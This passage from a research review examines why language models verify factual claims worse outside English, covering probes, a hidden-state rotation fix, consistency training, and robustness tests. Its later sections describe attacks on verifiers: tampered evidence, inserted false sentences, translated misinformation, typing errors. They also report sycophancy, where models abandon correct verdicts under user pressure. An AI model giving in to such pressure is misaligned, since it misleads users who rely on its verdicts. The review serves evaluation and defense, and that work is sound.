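where read-out loss is the probe's score minus the verdict's score. The probes averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 elsewhere, so about 0.026 of the gap comes from weaker representation of the claims. The output head fell 0.066 short of the probe in English and 0.086 short in the other languages, which accounts for the remaining 0.021.

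The split looks quite different across models. The last column gives scores after the researchers' correction, which the next part explains.

| AUROC | Verdict, English | Verdict, other languages | Weaker representation | Extra read-out loss | Other languages, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.030 | 0.087 | 0.829 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.809 |
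| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.865 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.844 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.830 | 0.051 | −0.006 | 0.840 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.883 |

The DeepSeek row includes Arabic, where the model scored only 0.642. The paper's average for DeepSeek, 0.861, evidently excludes Arabic. Including it raises the mean gap across models to 0.050.

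Most of the extra read-out loss comes from Llama-3B and Mistral-7B. The extra loss averages about 0.008 across the six larger models. Llama-3B's problem in Arabic is therefore well described as failing to state facts it represents, while Llama-70B's small gap comes almost entirely from weaker representation.

The probe also has an advantage over the output head because it trained on 750 labelled claims of the same kinds as the test claims, and it might have picked up patterns in their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this in some well-known English truth probes by comparing them with classifiers that see only the words. After training on statements about cities, the word-based classifier scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish–English translations, while the probes scored 96% and 99%. But with a 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements got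 only 7% right on "smaller than" statements, so probes can rely on wording too. None of the controls in *Fair Fact-Checking* tests its probe this way.

### Rotating the Arabic hidden states

If the information is present but the output head can't use it, moving the hidden states to where the head expects them should improve the verdict. The correction in *Fair Fact-Checking*, called RoSh for "rotation" and "shift", does this in three steps. It subtracts the average Arabic hidden state, rotates the result, and adds the average English hidden state:

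corrected h = (h − Arabic mean) × R + English mean.

To find the rotation R, let A contain the centred Arabic hidden states, one claim per row, and let B contain the centred English ones in the same order. R should bring A × R as close as possible to B without stretching anything. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Multiply the transpose of A by B, split the product into UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains only stretching, and drop the stretching:

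R = UVᵀ.

The paper's example uses hidden states with three numbers and an output head that reads only the first of them.

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic, centred | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

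In English, the first number is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones. In Arabic, it is 4 or 6 for both kinds, so a verdict based on it is no better than chance. The second number still separates them, at 7 for true claims and 3 for false ones. Subtracting the Arabic mean, (5, 5, 0), and then rotating by 90 degrees moves that difference into the first number. The final step, adding the English mean, changes nothing here because that mean is zero. Each Arabic claim then has the same coordinates as its English counterpart.

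In a real model, the researchers apply the correction at up to three layers, only at the position where the answer begins. For each language, they try candidate layers and keep those that raise AUROC most on the fitting claims. This choice uses truth labels, although the rotation doesn't. The model's weights and English verdicts don't change.

#### What the correction achieved

The correction raised the average outside English from 0.823 to 0.859 and closed 75% of the gap, averaged over models, or about 68% with DeepSeek's Arabic scores included. In Arabic, Llama-3B rose from 0.523 to 0.841, but Mistral-7B reached only 0.674 and DeepSeek only 0.658.

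A rotation keeps all distances, so it can't add information about a claim or remove distracting detail. The gains must come from the rest of the model making better use of information already present. The controls, averaged over all eight models and the seven languages other than English, support this.

| Change to the hidden states | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full correction | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
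| Shift only | 0.834 |
| No change | 0.820 |
| Correct map at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |

The unconstrained map can stretch and flatten as well as rotate, so it can fit the 750 pairs of claims more closely. It does worse than no change because 750 pairs are too few to fit such a map in a space with thousands of dimensions, and it distorts claims outside those pairs. More pairs or better tuning might fix this, but there is independent evidence that such maps are unreliable. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, tested INCLINE, an earlier method of this type, on three models. INCLINE lowered their accuracy by 0.4, 2.8 and 16 points on BMLAMA, the collection of facts from which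 the RoSh claims also come.

Alignment with English alone can't easily explain why Mistral-7B, after correction, scored 0.896 in Portuguese but 0.834 in English. It also scored higher in Polish, German and Russian than in English. The layer search may be responsible, since it used labelled claims to tune the model for each of those languages but not for English. In English, the output head also performs worse than the probe, so comparable tuning might raise the English scores and restore some of the gap between English and the other languages. The control that fits English to itself can't test this, because it leaves the model unchanged by design.

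### Twin cities and shared borders

All 1,500 claims in the paper come from the 18 sentence templates it lists, and none of these templates resembles news, although the paper describes the claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Three templates produce 73% of the claims: twinned cities (573), shared borders (308) and official languages (217). A typical claim is "Colorado shares border with Wyoming."

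No template involves a date, so nothing in the set resembles the Howrah claim. A model could also judge many of these claims by whether the two names often appear together, in which case the probe might be detecting familiar pairs rather than truth. The templates don't inflect nouns, so the Polish version of "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria" is ungrammatical. Such errors may explain a little of the gap.

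Other work on English suggests that probes would do worse on the claims fact-checkers handle. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes work mainly for simple recall and fail when a model has to compute intermediate results. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 16 models, reports that probes often confidently label statements true or false when they are neither.

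None of the eight languages in *Fair Fact-Checking* is low-resource, and the newest model dates from January 2025. The models always gave a one-word verdict with no reasoning before it. Reasoning first might remove some of the read-out loss, because Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* trains probes on mixed Hindi and English, but probes in languages such as Wolof or Twi would test the first view much better.

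### Hindi and Thai

The nearest substitute is a test in *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which used about 6,100 true and false statements, each available in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai. One method asks the model directly whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". Another compares the probability the model assigns to the claim's wording after an introduction to a factual statement with the probability it assigns after an introduction to a non-factual one, without asking for a verdict.

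| AUROC | English | Spanish | French | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0.744 | 0.720 | 0.708 | 0.640 | 0.628 |
| Comparing likelihoods | 0.778 | 0.731 | 0.714 | 0.581 | 0.601 |

Scoring claims by their likelihood instead of asking the model for a verdict improved results in English but worsened them in Hindi and Thai. If the model had the facts in those two languages and only failed to state the verdict, the change should have helped there too. This suggests that the model represents the facts less well in Hindi and Thai, though a sentence's likelihood also depends on more than its truth. Srey and colleagues improved the scores by aligning claims with their English versions, without truth labels in the target language, so at least part of the loss is recoverable.

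Their results also show that calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, can mislead when considered alone. Comparing likelihoods gave an average calibration error of 6 points in Hindi and 16 in English. Hindi looks better mainly because the probabilities stayed near 50%, which tells the user almost nothing.

### Latent-space intervention

The closest alternative to RoSh is latent-space intervention (Ghorbanpour et al., 2026). It trains autoencoders, small networks that compress and rebuild a hidden state, to map different languages into one shared space. Its main aim is to make answers agree across languages without lowering accuracy.

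*Fair Fact-Checking* compares the two methods on KLAR, a test of factual recall, using three models with 8 billion parameters. RoSh raised accuracy in languages other than English by 5.6 points on average and agreement with English by 5.5. The reported gains from latent-space intervention were 0.4 and 1.0 points.

The comparison is indirect because the RoSh paper tested only its own method, took the rival's figures from the other method's paper and used a different split of the data. Its starting accuracy was also 2 to 4 points lower, which left more room for improvement. That is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but someone should run both methods on the same questions.

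### Answers that vary too much

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a model usually leans towards the same answer in every language, but less firmly outside the language in which it learned the fact.

One of their questions, from a Hindi source, asks when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers 1992 in Hindi, and its answers in other languages scatter around 1992. If the fact were unavailable in Hebrew, for example, the Hebrew answers should be more or less random years. Suppose the model says 1992 in 80% of its Hindi answers and 40% of its Hebrew ones, with the rest spread over many other years. A single Hebrew answer would then usually be wrong, but the most common of ten would probably be right.

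The researchers collected ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the questions came from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. For about 90% of those questions, the averaged answers in the source language and in the other languages differed no more than rewordings of a correct answer would. On multiple-choice questions with mixed languages, agreement was about 95%. Both figures measure agreement, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in every language also scores well.

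Varying answers can't explain Llama-3B's failure in Arabic. Lower confidence alone leaves AUROC unchanged, but Llama-3B's ranking in Arabic is close to random, so asking it ten times wouldn't help. Variance fits large models better, since they are often nearly as good in other languages as in English and lose accuracy because their answers vary. Piratla and colleagues add that this explanation won't apply to languages a model hasn't seen.

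Names seem to cause much of the inconsistency. When the researchers put names from the source language into the translated question, Gemini 2.0 models closed 60% to 70% of the gap. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports a similar benefit from adding the English name of a question's subject. For the Howrah claim, this would mean writing "Howrah Bridge" next to हावड़ा पुल and leaving the rest in Hindi. This is easy to try and requires no access to the model's hidden states.

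### Training models to answer consistently

Training can also remove at least some of the inconsistency. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a set of multiple-choice questions on 58,807 facts in 12 languages, including Bengali and Swahili. They used it to train OLMo-2, which learned mostly from English, and Qwen-2.5, which is more multilingual. Both models have 7 billion parameters.

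The method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question in all 12 languages, eight times. It earns a point for each correct answer and loses half a point for each answer that isn't among the options. If all 12 answers are correct, it earns a bonus point. Training then favours the sets of answers that scored above the average for that question.

On KLAR, where the model has to write the answer itself, Qwen's accuracy rose by 9.4 points in languages used in training and by 8.2 in ten others. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers added only 2.8 and 4.1 points. For OLMo, a method that treats the model's English answers as the standard worked even better, adding 11.8 and 8.9 points.

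Von Rad and colleagues also found that, on one Spanish question the untrained OLMo model got wrong, "London" ranked high in the later layers but "Londres" did not. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) likewise identifies translation back from English as one of two main sources of error in multilingual recall. The other is that the model underuses its more reliable English route to the fact. A verifier only has to choose between TRUE and FALSE, so translating the answer back matters less, and gains on KLAR may overstate how much the same training would improve verdicts.

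Another method, direct consistency optimisation, trains a model to rank candidate answers in the same order in every language. Qi and colleagues found it the most reliable of the methods they compared. It raised accuracy on BMLAMA by 13 to 20 points when they trained on all languages together. But the benefits mostly didn't carry over to tests with a different answer format, and neither Qi's nor von Rad's team trained models on true/false verdicts.

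A model's recall can improve in every language while the gap between better- and lower-resourced languages stays about the same. On *PolyFact*'s own questions, before training, Qwen scored 12 points lower in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili than in the nine better-resourced languages. All four training methods raised its scores in both groups but left a gap of 11 to 14 points.

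## Do attacks and altered evidence do more harm outside English?

No published study appears to have measured how much attacks reduce a leading model's performance at claim verification in both English and another language. The closest experiments mostly use open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and some measure something else, such as a tendency to call everything true.

### True facts and their false variants

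In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each. Two versions replace the subject or the object with a random entity. The other two use an entity that Wikidata links to the same property, which makes the result more plausible. For example, if the fact is "The Howrah Bridge is in India", a random swap might give "Mozart is in India" and a more plausible one "The Golden Gate Bridge is in India".

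Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the facts and their variants into sentences in English, five other European languages, Korean and Japanese. Five models, including Gemini, then judged every sentence without evidence. The prompt was always in English and allowed "true", "false" or "unsure".

Llama 3.1 8B accepted 80% of the true statements in English and 88% in Korean. It rejected 76% of the false statements with a plausible new subject in English, but only 29% in Korean. Llama scores only about 5 points lower in Korean than in German on a common multiple-choice exam, but the difference on these false statements was 26 points. Multiple-choice exams can't measure a tendency to accept statements whether or not they are true, because a model can't accept every option in a question.

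#### Sensitivity and bias

A verifier that calls almost everything true will do well on true statements whatever it knows. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates this bias from sensitivity, the ability to tell true statements from false ones. Let H be the share of true statements that the verifier accepts (hits) and F the share of false statements that it accepts (false alarms). The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

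sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F),

bias c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

A d′ of 0 means guessing. A negative c means the verifier leans towards "true", and a positive c means it leans towards "false".

In English, Llama labels 80.1% of true claims "true" (H = 0.801) and 23.6% of false claims "true" (F = 1 − 0.764 = 0.236), so d′, which measures how well it separates the two, is 0.845 + 0.719 = 1.56. In Korean, H rises to 0.884 and F to 0.706, so d′ falls to 1.195 − 0.542 = 0.65. Llama is therefore more biased toward answering "true" in Korean and also much worse at telling true claims from false ones.

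Park and colleagues do not report d′, but it can be calculated from their accuracy figures. They count "unsure" as wrong, which has little effect on Llama because it almost never gave that answer, but Qwen3-14B gave it about a fifth of the time. Counting "unsure" as wrong gives Qwen3-14B a d′ of 0.69 in English and −0.12 in Korean. The Korean figure misleadingly suggests that it was guessing, because the calculation treats "unsure" as "false" for true statements and as "true" for false ones. Among its definite answers, d′ is 1.67 in English and 0.97 in Korean.

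The next table leaves out "unsure" answers for all models and uses the false statements with a plausible new subject.

| | d′, English | d′, Korean | d′, Japanese | Bias c, English | Bias c, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.41 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.67 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.49 | 0.76 | 0.71 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
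| Qwen3-8B | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With 500 statements of each kind, chance can move a d′ value by almost 0.2. If Llama's underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width, its d′ values correspond to an AUROC of about 0.87 in English and 0.68 in Korean.

All five models are less sensitive in Korean and Japanese than in English. Among the three most sensitive models, Gemini's sensitivity falls the least, though it wrote the test sentences, which may have helped it. Llama and Qwen3-14B have opposite biases. In Korean, Llama confirms many false claims, while Qwen3-14B denies most true ones. Park and colleagues noticed Qwen's bias too, and they warn against reading its high rejection rates in Korean as better fact-checking.

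Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese, which fits the view that the gap depends on how developers trained each model. Mistral's developers say it supports Korean, but its sensitivity still falls by half. Park and colleagues also tested a smaller set of facts in Arabic and found that Llama did badly and Mistral did not. But Mistral accepted only 69% of the true Arabic statements and rejected 60% of the plausible false ones, for a d′ of 0.74, about the same as in Korean. Gemini reached 1.53 on the same statements, so it was possible to judge them more accurately.

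#### Do more plausible falsehoods do more harm?

Llama scores 4 points lower on false statements than on true ones in English, and 59 points lower in Korean. These results are better evidence of a difference between languages in telling true from false than of greater vulnerability to attack in Korean, because a verifier that always answered "true" would show a 100-point gap even without an attack.

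Comparing plausible swaps with random ones is a fairer test of deception, because both produce false statements. With subject swaps, Llama rejected 76% of plausible falsehoods and 70% of random ones in English, and 29% and 25% in Korean. With object swaps, it again rejected more plausible falsehoods than random ones in English (76% against 67%), but fewer in Korean (30% against 35%) and Japanese (23% against 28%). Plausible object swaps may therefore mislead Llama slightly more than random ones in those two languages, though differences this small could be due to chance. Across all models, languages and types of swap, models rejected plausible falsehoods at least as often as random ones in 59 of 80 comparisons.

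Park and colleagues suggest that nonsensical statements lead to unstable answers because they are unlike anything in the training data. It may also matter that a model can reject the Golden Gate Bridge claim by recalling where the bridge is, but has probably learned nothing about which country Mozart is "in". The labels also contain errors, because Wikidata is incomplete and any statement missing from it counts as false. Some plausible swaps may therefore be true, but they would be true in every language.

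### Altered evidence in four languages

Shah attacked the evidence rather than the claim. The evidence for each claim was the fact-checking article that EuroVerdict links to it. Shah first used GPT-4o-mini to remove the sentences that gave away the verdict, then damaged the articles in four ways, each at strengths of 40% and 70%: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, changing details in those similar sentences, or replacing sentences with unrelated ones in the same language.

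Changing details did the most damage. These are Llama 3.1 8B's results:

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 80.0% | 70.5% |
| Details changed, 40% | 22.1% | 30.5% |
| Details changed, 70% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
| Attack drop at 70% | 63 points | 46 points |
| Share of the original score lost | 79% | 66% |

Performance fell less in German than in English on both measures. Llama's scores started low in Greek and Romanian, so they could fall by at most 25 and 18 points, respectively.

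Shah concludes that the absolute gap between high- and low-resource languages widens as the damage gets worse. That can't be right for Llama when details are changed. Its English score started 62 points above its Romanian score, but with 70% of the details changed, the English score was only 16.8%, so the gap was at most 17 points. Romanian could still have lost a larger share of its original score than English, but only if Llama got seven or fewer of the 190 claims right in Romanian at that point.

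The conclusion might hold for milder damage, or for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose scores in Greek and Romanian could drop further. Shah shows those scores only in charts, without the figures needed to check this.

#### Scoring errors and changed answers

Shah must have calculated German accuracy over all 190 claims, although the paper says accuracy covers only claims labelled "refuted", of which German has 109. The German score of 70.53% is 134 out of 190, and no whole number out of 109 gives that percentage.

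If Shah compared each answer with the claim's own label, damaged evidence could have raised the German score. The correct label is "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" for 81 of the German claims but only 9 of the English ones, and a model with damaged evidence is likely to answer "not enough evidence" more often. If Shah instead counted every answer of "refuted" as correct, at least 25 of the 134 German answers counted as correct were wrong. Either way, the smaller German drop is weak evidence that Llama resists attacks better in German.

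Changing the evidence can also change the right answer. Suppose an edit makes an article say that the Howrah Bridge opened in 1965. The evidence now supports that false claim, and the prompt told the models to base their answers on the evidence. A model that answers "supported" has read the article correctly but loses a point. Deleting the key sentences has a similar effect, since "not enough evidence" may become the right answer. A model that ignored the articles would look perfectly robust in this test.

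Deleting a random 40% of an article's sentences lowered Llama's German score by 21 points, but replacing 40% with unrelated ones lowered it by only 4. Both changes remove information, but Llama may have been more likely to answer "refuted" when the article was longer, whatever it contained.

#### How well the models explained their verdicts

Ratings of Llama's explanations support the conclusion better than the accuracy scores do. DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.1 and Shah each rated its explanations for 15 claims per language, with the original evidence and with 70% of the details changed. An explanation could get up to 25 points for its logic, its use of the evidence and its freedom from three kinds of bias. The table shows how far the average rating fell.

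| Rater | English | German | Greek | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

All three raters recorded larger falls in Greek and Romanian than in English. The two model judges assessed how well Llama used the evidence it was given, so a change in the right answer matters less for their ratings than for accuracy. But 15 claims is a very small sample, and the difference from English was only 0.4 points in Shah's own ratings.

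### A false sentence in another language

An attacker can also add false evidence without changing the rest. Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021) tested this in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?* using question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a passage. They turned each question into a statement with a wrong answer and inserted it into the passage. People could easily spot the odd sentence.

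The attack, an added sentence, lowered the multilingual model's F1 score from 80.4 to 11.8 when the question, passage and added sentence were all in English. The researchers then mixed the languages of questions and passages, using seven languages. Over all combinations, the average score was 52.1 without the attack. It fell to 24.8 when the added sentence was in the language of the passage, 17.2 when the sentence was in English and 7.5 when the sentence was in the language of the question.

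At worst, the attack reduced the model's score by 86%, compared with 85% when everything was in English, though the drop in points was smaller than in English. The attack was therefore no more harmful outside English overall, but its effect depended heavily on the language the attacker chose.

The added sentence repeats most of the question's words, which probably explains why it worked best in the question's language. English also had a strong effect, perhaps because the model had learned the task only from English questions. The model dates from the BERT era, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a modern verifier. If the pattern holds, a false page in English could mislead a verifier about a Hindi claim even when most of the other evidence is in Hindi.

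### The same typing errors in several languages

The closest thing to a matched test of small edits comes from outside fact-checking. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that uses each language's keyboard layout to make realistic typing errors, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour. They used it in 12 languages to test 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters on reading comprehension, general knowledge, maths, translation and inference.

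They published average scores for eight of the languages, on clean text and on text with about one error per ten words. The table shows the drop in points between the two. A negative number means the score rose.

| | English | German | French | Greek | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
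| OLMo | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 6.6 |

Attacks hurt Gemma more outside English, particularly in languages with other scripts. Qwen mostly doesn't show this pattern, because typing errors hurt it more in English than in five of the other seven languages. Bengali is the one clear exception. OLMo, which was trained mainly on English text, had its score fall by about the same amount in every language except Russian. Zhao and colleagues write that English is consistently among the most robust languages, but this holds for Gemma and OLMo, not Qwen, even when the drop is measured as a share of the score before the attack.

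Russian had the largest drop for both Gemma and OLMo, even though it has far more training text than Bengali or Hindi. This is also evidence against a simple link between the amount of training text and the size of the drop.

These averages combine different tasks, and not every task was available in every language. Gemma's rise in English gives some idea of the noise, since typing errors are unlikely to help. The errors may also differ in severity between languages, although the researchers tried to match them. On average, native speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences with errors to be natural in English, but only 6 in Arabic.

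The inference task matters most for fact-checking because the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, much as a verifier compares a claim with evidence. Typing errors did the least damage on this task, and Qwen's average score barely changed at this error rate. Light typing errors therefore probably harm a verifier less than the table suggests, in English and elsewhere. The program never altered numbers, so the test did not measure the effect of a mistyped date.

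### Getting false text past a detector by translating it

Translating a false claim can be enough to attack a fact-checking system. *Toward a Safer Web* (Aldahoul and Zaki, 2025) considers a scenario in which someone translates a false story to hide it from an English fact-checking database. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to expand 5,000 false and 2,000 true English headlines into a few lines each and translate them into French, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. They then added a request to translate the text into English.

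Llama 3.1 8B on its own rejected none of the false French texts. It translated them as asked, which is what most people want from a translator, so the 0% score doesn't show that it would classify them as true. When the researchers asked it directly whether English headlines contained misinformation, it correctly classified 53% of the false ones and 69% of the true ones.

Their own system first searches a database of known false headlines for the closest match to the text. It then uses Llama to check whether the text and the headline make the same claim. The table shows results with two search models.

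| Language of the text | False flagged, OpenAI search | True passed, OpenAI search | False flagged, E5 search | True passed, E5 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 97.7% | 87.3% | 97.2% | 92.7% |
| Spanish | 97.9% | 90.9% | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| Chinese | 96.4% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Arabic | 97.3% | 88.7% | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| Hindi | 95.2% | 87.4% | 96.9% | 87.3% |

For comparison, with OpenAI's search model, the system flagged 99.8% of false headlines and passed 85.3% of true ones when it received them in English as a direct question. Translating a false story therefore does very little to get it past this system. Hindi had the lowest average of the two rates with all three search models the researchers tried. The expanded texts had no English version, so the small losses could come from the expansion as well as the language.

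The task was also much easier than checking a new claim. Every false text came from a headline that was already in the database, so the system only had to recognise it. The system would find no match for a rumour that no fact-checker had covered. It might also flag a true correction, because a correction is about the same subject as the rumour.

#### Detecting fake news in 79 languages

*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger dataset covering more languages, but leaves out the comparison that would answer the question. The dataset has over 200,000 real and fake texts in 79 languages, 59 of which the paper classes as low-resource. Language models wrote or edited many of the fakes using 36 manipulation tactics. The detectors had to label each text real or fake without any evidence.

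Small models fine-tuned on one set of languages and tested on others averaged a macro-F1 of 82 in high-resource languages and 72 in low-resource ones. Training on all the languages together raised these scores to 85 and 81. Results varied among the prompted models, none of which had more than 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61 in low-resource languages and 54 in high-resource ones. Qwen3-8B scored about the same in both groups with English prompts (65 and 66), but with prompts in the language of the text, it fell to 51 in low-resource languages and stayed at 65 in high-resource ones.

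High scores on this dataset may be weak evidence that a model can spot falsehoods. The best fine-tuned model averaged 97 on it but 47.5 on texts from 28 other sources. The model had probably learned quirks of the dataset, some of which may have come from the quality filter, which applied stricter standards to machine-written real news than to fake news.

Lucas and colleagues did not break down their results by manipulation tactic, so the results don't show whether any tactic works better in, say, Yoruba than in English. The data include the tactic labels, so other researchers could make that comparison.

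### Pressure from users

A model can also reach a false verdict by giving in to a user who insists they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B was sycophantic 29 percentage points more often in languages it had not been trained for than in high-resource ones. Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M were about equally sycophantic in high- and low-resource languages, but they too were much more sycophantic in languages missing from their training. This supports the view that developers can close such gaps one language at a time.

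A model that gives in to pressure may or may not have been able to answer correctly without it. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates these two cases in six languages. Most of the correct answers that Qwen abandoned were in English, its strongest language. A model can abandon a correct answer only if it had one, so in its weaker languages it has fewer chances to fail this way and more chances to be wrong because it lacks the knowledge.

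*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also cites conflicting earlier findings. Some work found that models corrected false health queries more often in Hindi than in English, while other work found more sycophancy outside English. In the paper's own tests, models often buried their corrections among hedges and polite agreement in all five languages tested (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba). The earlier findings may therefore conflict partly because researchers differ on whether a hesitant correction counts.

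### Propaganda and leading chatbots

The best evidence on leading chatbots comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek, on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin answers.

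The audit attributes the difference to the sources the chatbots found. Mistral's chatbot debunked a false claim about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president when asked in English, but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Chinese-language sites of the Russian state outlet Sputnik appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, while no Sputnik site appeared in the English ones. If this explanation is right, even a model that reads Mandarin perfectly could be misled, because the attack is on the evidence. The audit did not test the explanation by giving the chatbots the same sources in both languages.

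Each chatbot gave 20 answers per language, so Meta's rise from 10% to 25%, the largest relative increase, means five false answers instead of two. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The language gap was also wider for claims about the West (15% in English and 25% in Mandarin) than for claims about Taiwan (33% and 38%), although one might expect Chinese state media to influence coverage of Taiwan more.

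An earlier audit of ten chatbots in seven languages also found large differences. The chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, according to NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025). But NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025) reports that French, not English, had the lowest failure rate, at 34%. These rates count refusals to answer as failures, so they don't show how often the chatbots repeated something false.

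The 2026 audit by Lin and Blachez tested each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt from someone trying to produce misinformation. But its figures for each language combine the neutral and leading questions, and it doesn't give separate English and Mandarin results for the third kind of prompt, so readers can't calculate how much performance drops under attack in each language.

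## Does translating the claim into English solve the problem?

Translating a claim into English could help a model that reads English well but Wolof badly, and searching in English would reach the largest body of evidence. Neither step requires changing the model's weights. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) describes early work in which prompts translated into English often led to more accurate verdicts than the originals.

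In pre-translation, a separate system such as Google Translate translates the claim into English before it reaches the verifier. In self-translation, the verifier itself translates the claim into English and then checks the translation. Self-translation needs no second system, but a model that handles a language poorly will probably translate it poorly.

### Fifteen languages, translated both ways

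Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy*, compared both methods with leaving the claim untranslated. They took 600 X-Fact claims from each of five language families and asked for one of five labels for each claim, without supplying evidence. For self-translation, the model translated the claim in one chat and judged it in a new one, where it couldn't see the original.

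The table averages accuracy over GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Mistral Large 2 and three sizes of Llama 3.1. A reply without a clear label counts as wrong. The last column shows what a verifier would score by always giving the family's most common label.

| | Original language | Self-translation | Google Translate | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (4 languages) | 28% | 21% | 20% | 30% |
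| Slavic (3) | 30% | 21% | 20% | 31% |
| Turkic (2) | 22% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Indo-Aryan (5) | 22% | 24% | 24% | 35% |
| Georgian | 5% | 20% | 18% | 20% |

Singhal, Shao and colleagues conclude that judging a claim in its original language works better for well-resourced languages, and that translating it helps for low-resource ones. The average scores fit this conclusion, but almost every score in their table is no higher than a verifier could get without reading the claims, so the comparison is between methods that mostly failed.

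The clearest example is Georgian, where translating the claims into English raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy from 0% to 23%, which is roughly chance. The model had given a definite answer to every original claim, and because the labels are evenly spread, guessing would have got about 120 right. Something other than the model's poor Georgian must therefore explain the zero, perhaps the prompt or the way the researchers matched replies to labels. Translation fixed that fault, whatever it was, but the model still wasn't doing much to verify the claims.

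The Indo-Aryan gain from self-translation may be larger than it looks. Two of the Llama results for these languages repeat counts that appear elsewhere in the paper, which suggests copying errors. Without those two models, the gain is 5 points instead of 2.

The losses in Romance languages come partly from claims left without a clear label. Llama 3.1 70B gave no clear label for 30 Romance claims in the original and for 175 after translating them. Among the claims it did label, its accuracy hardly changed (30% before, 29% after). GPT-4o Mini, however, labelled every translated Slavic claim, and its accuracy still fell from 34% to 22%. One possible reason is that the models saw X-Fact's claims in training, as the researchers acknowledge they may have, and a model that recognises a Polish claim from a Polish fact-check may not recognise it in English.

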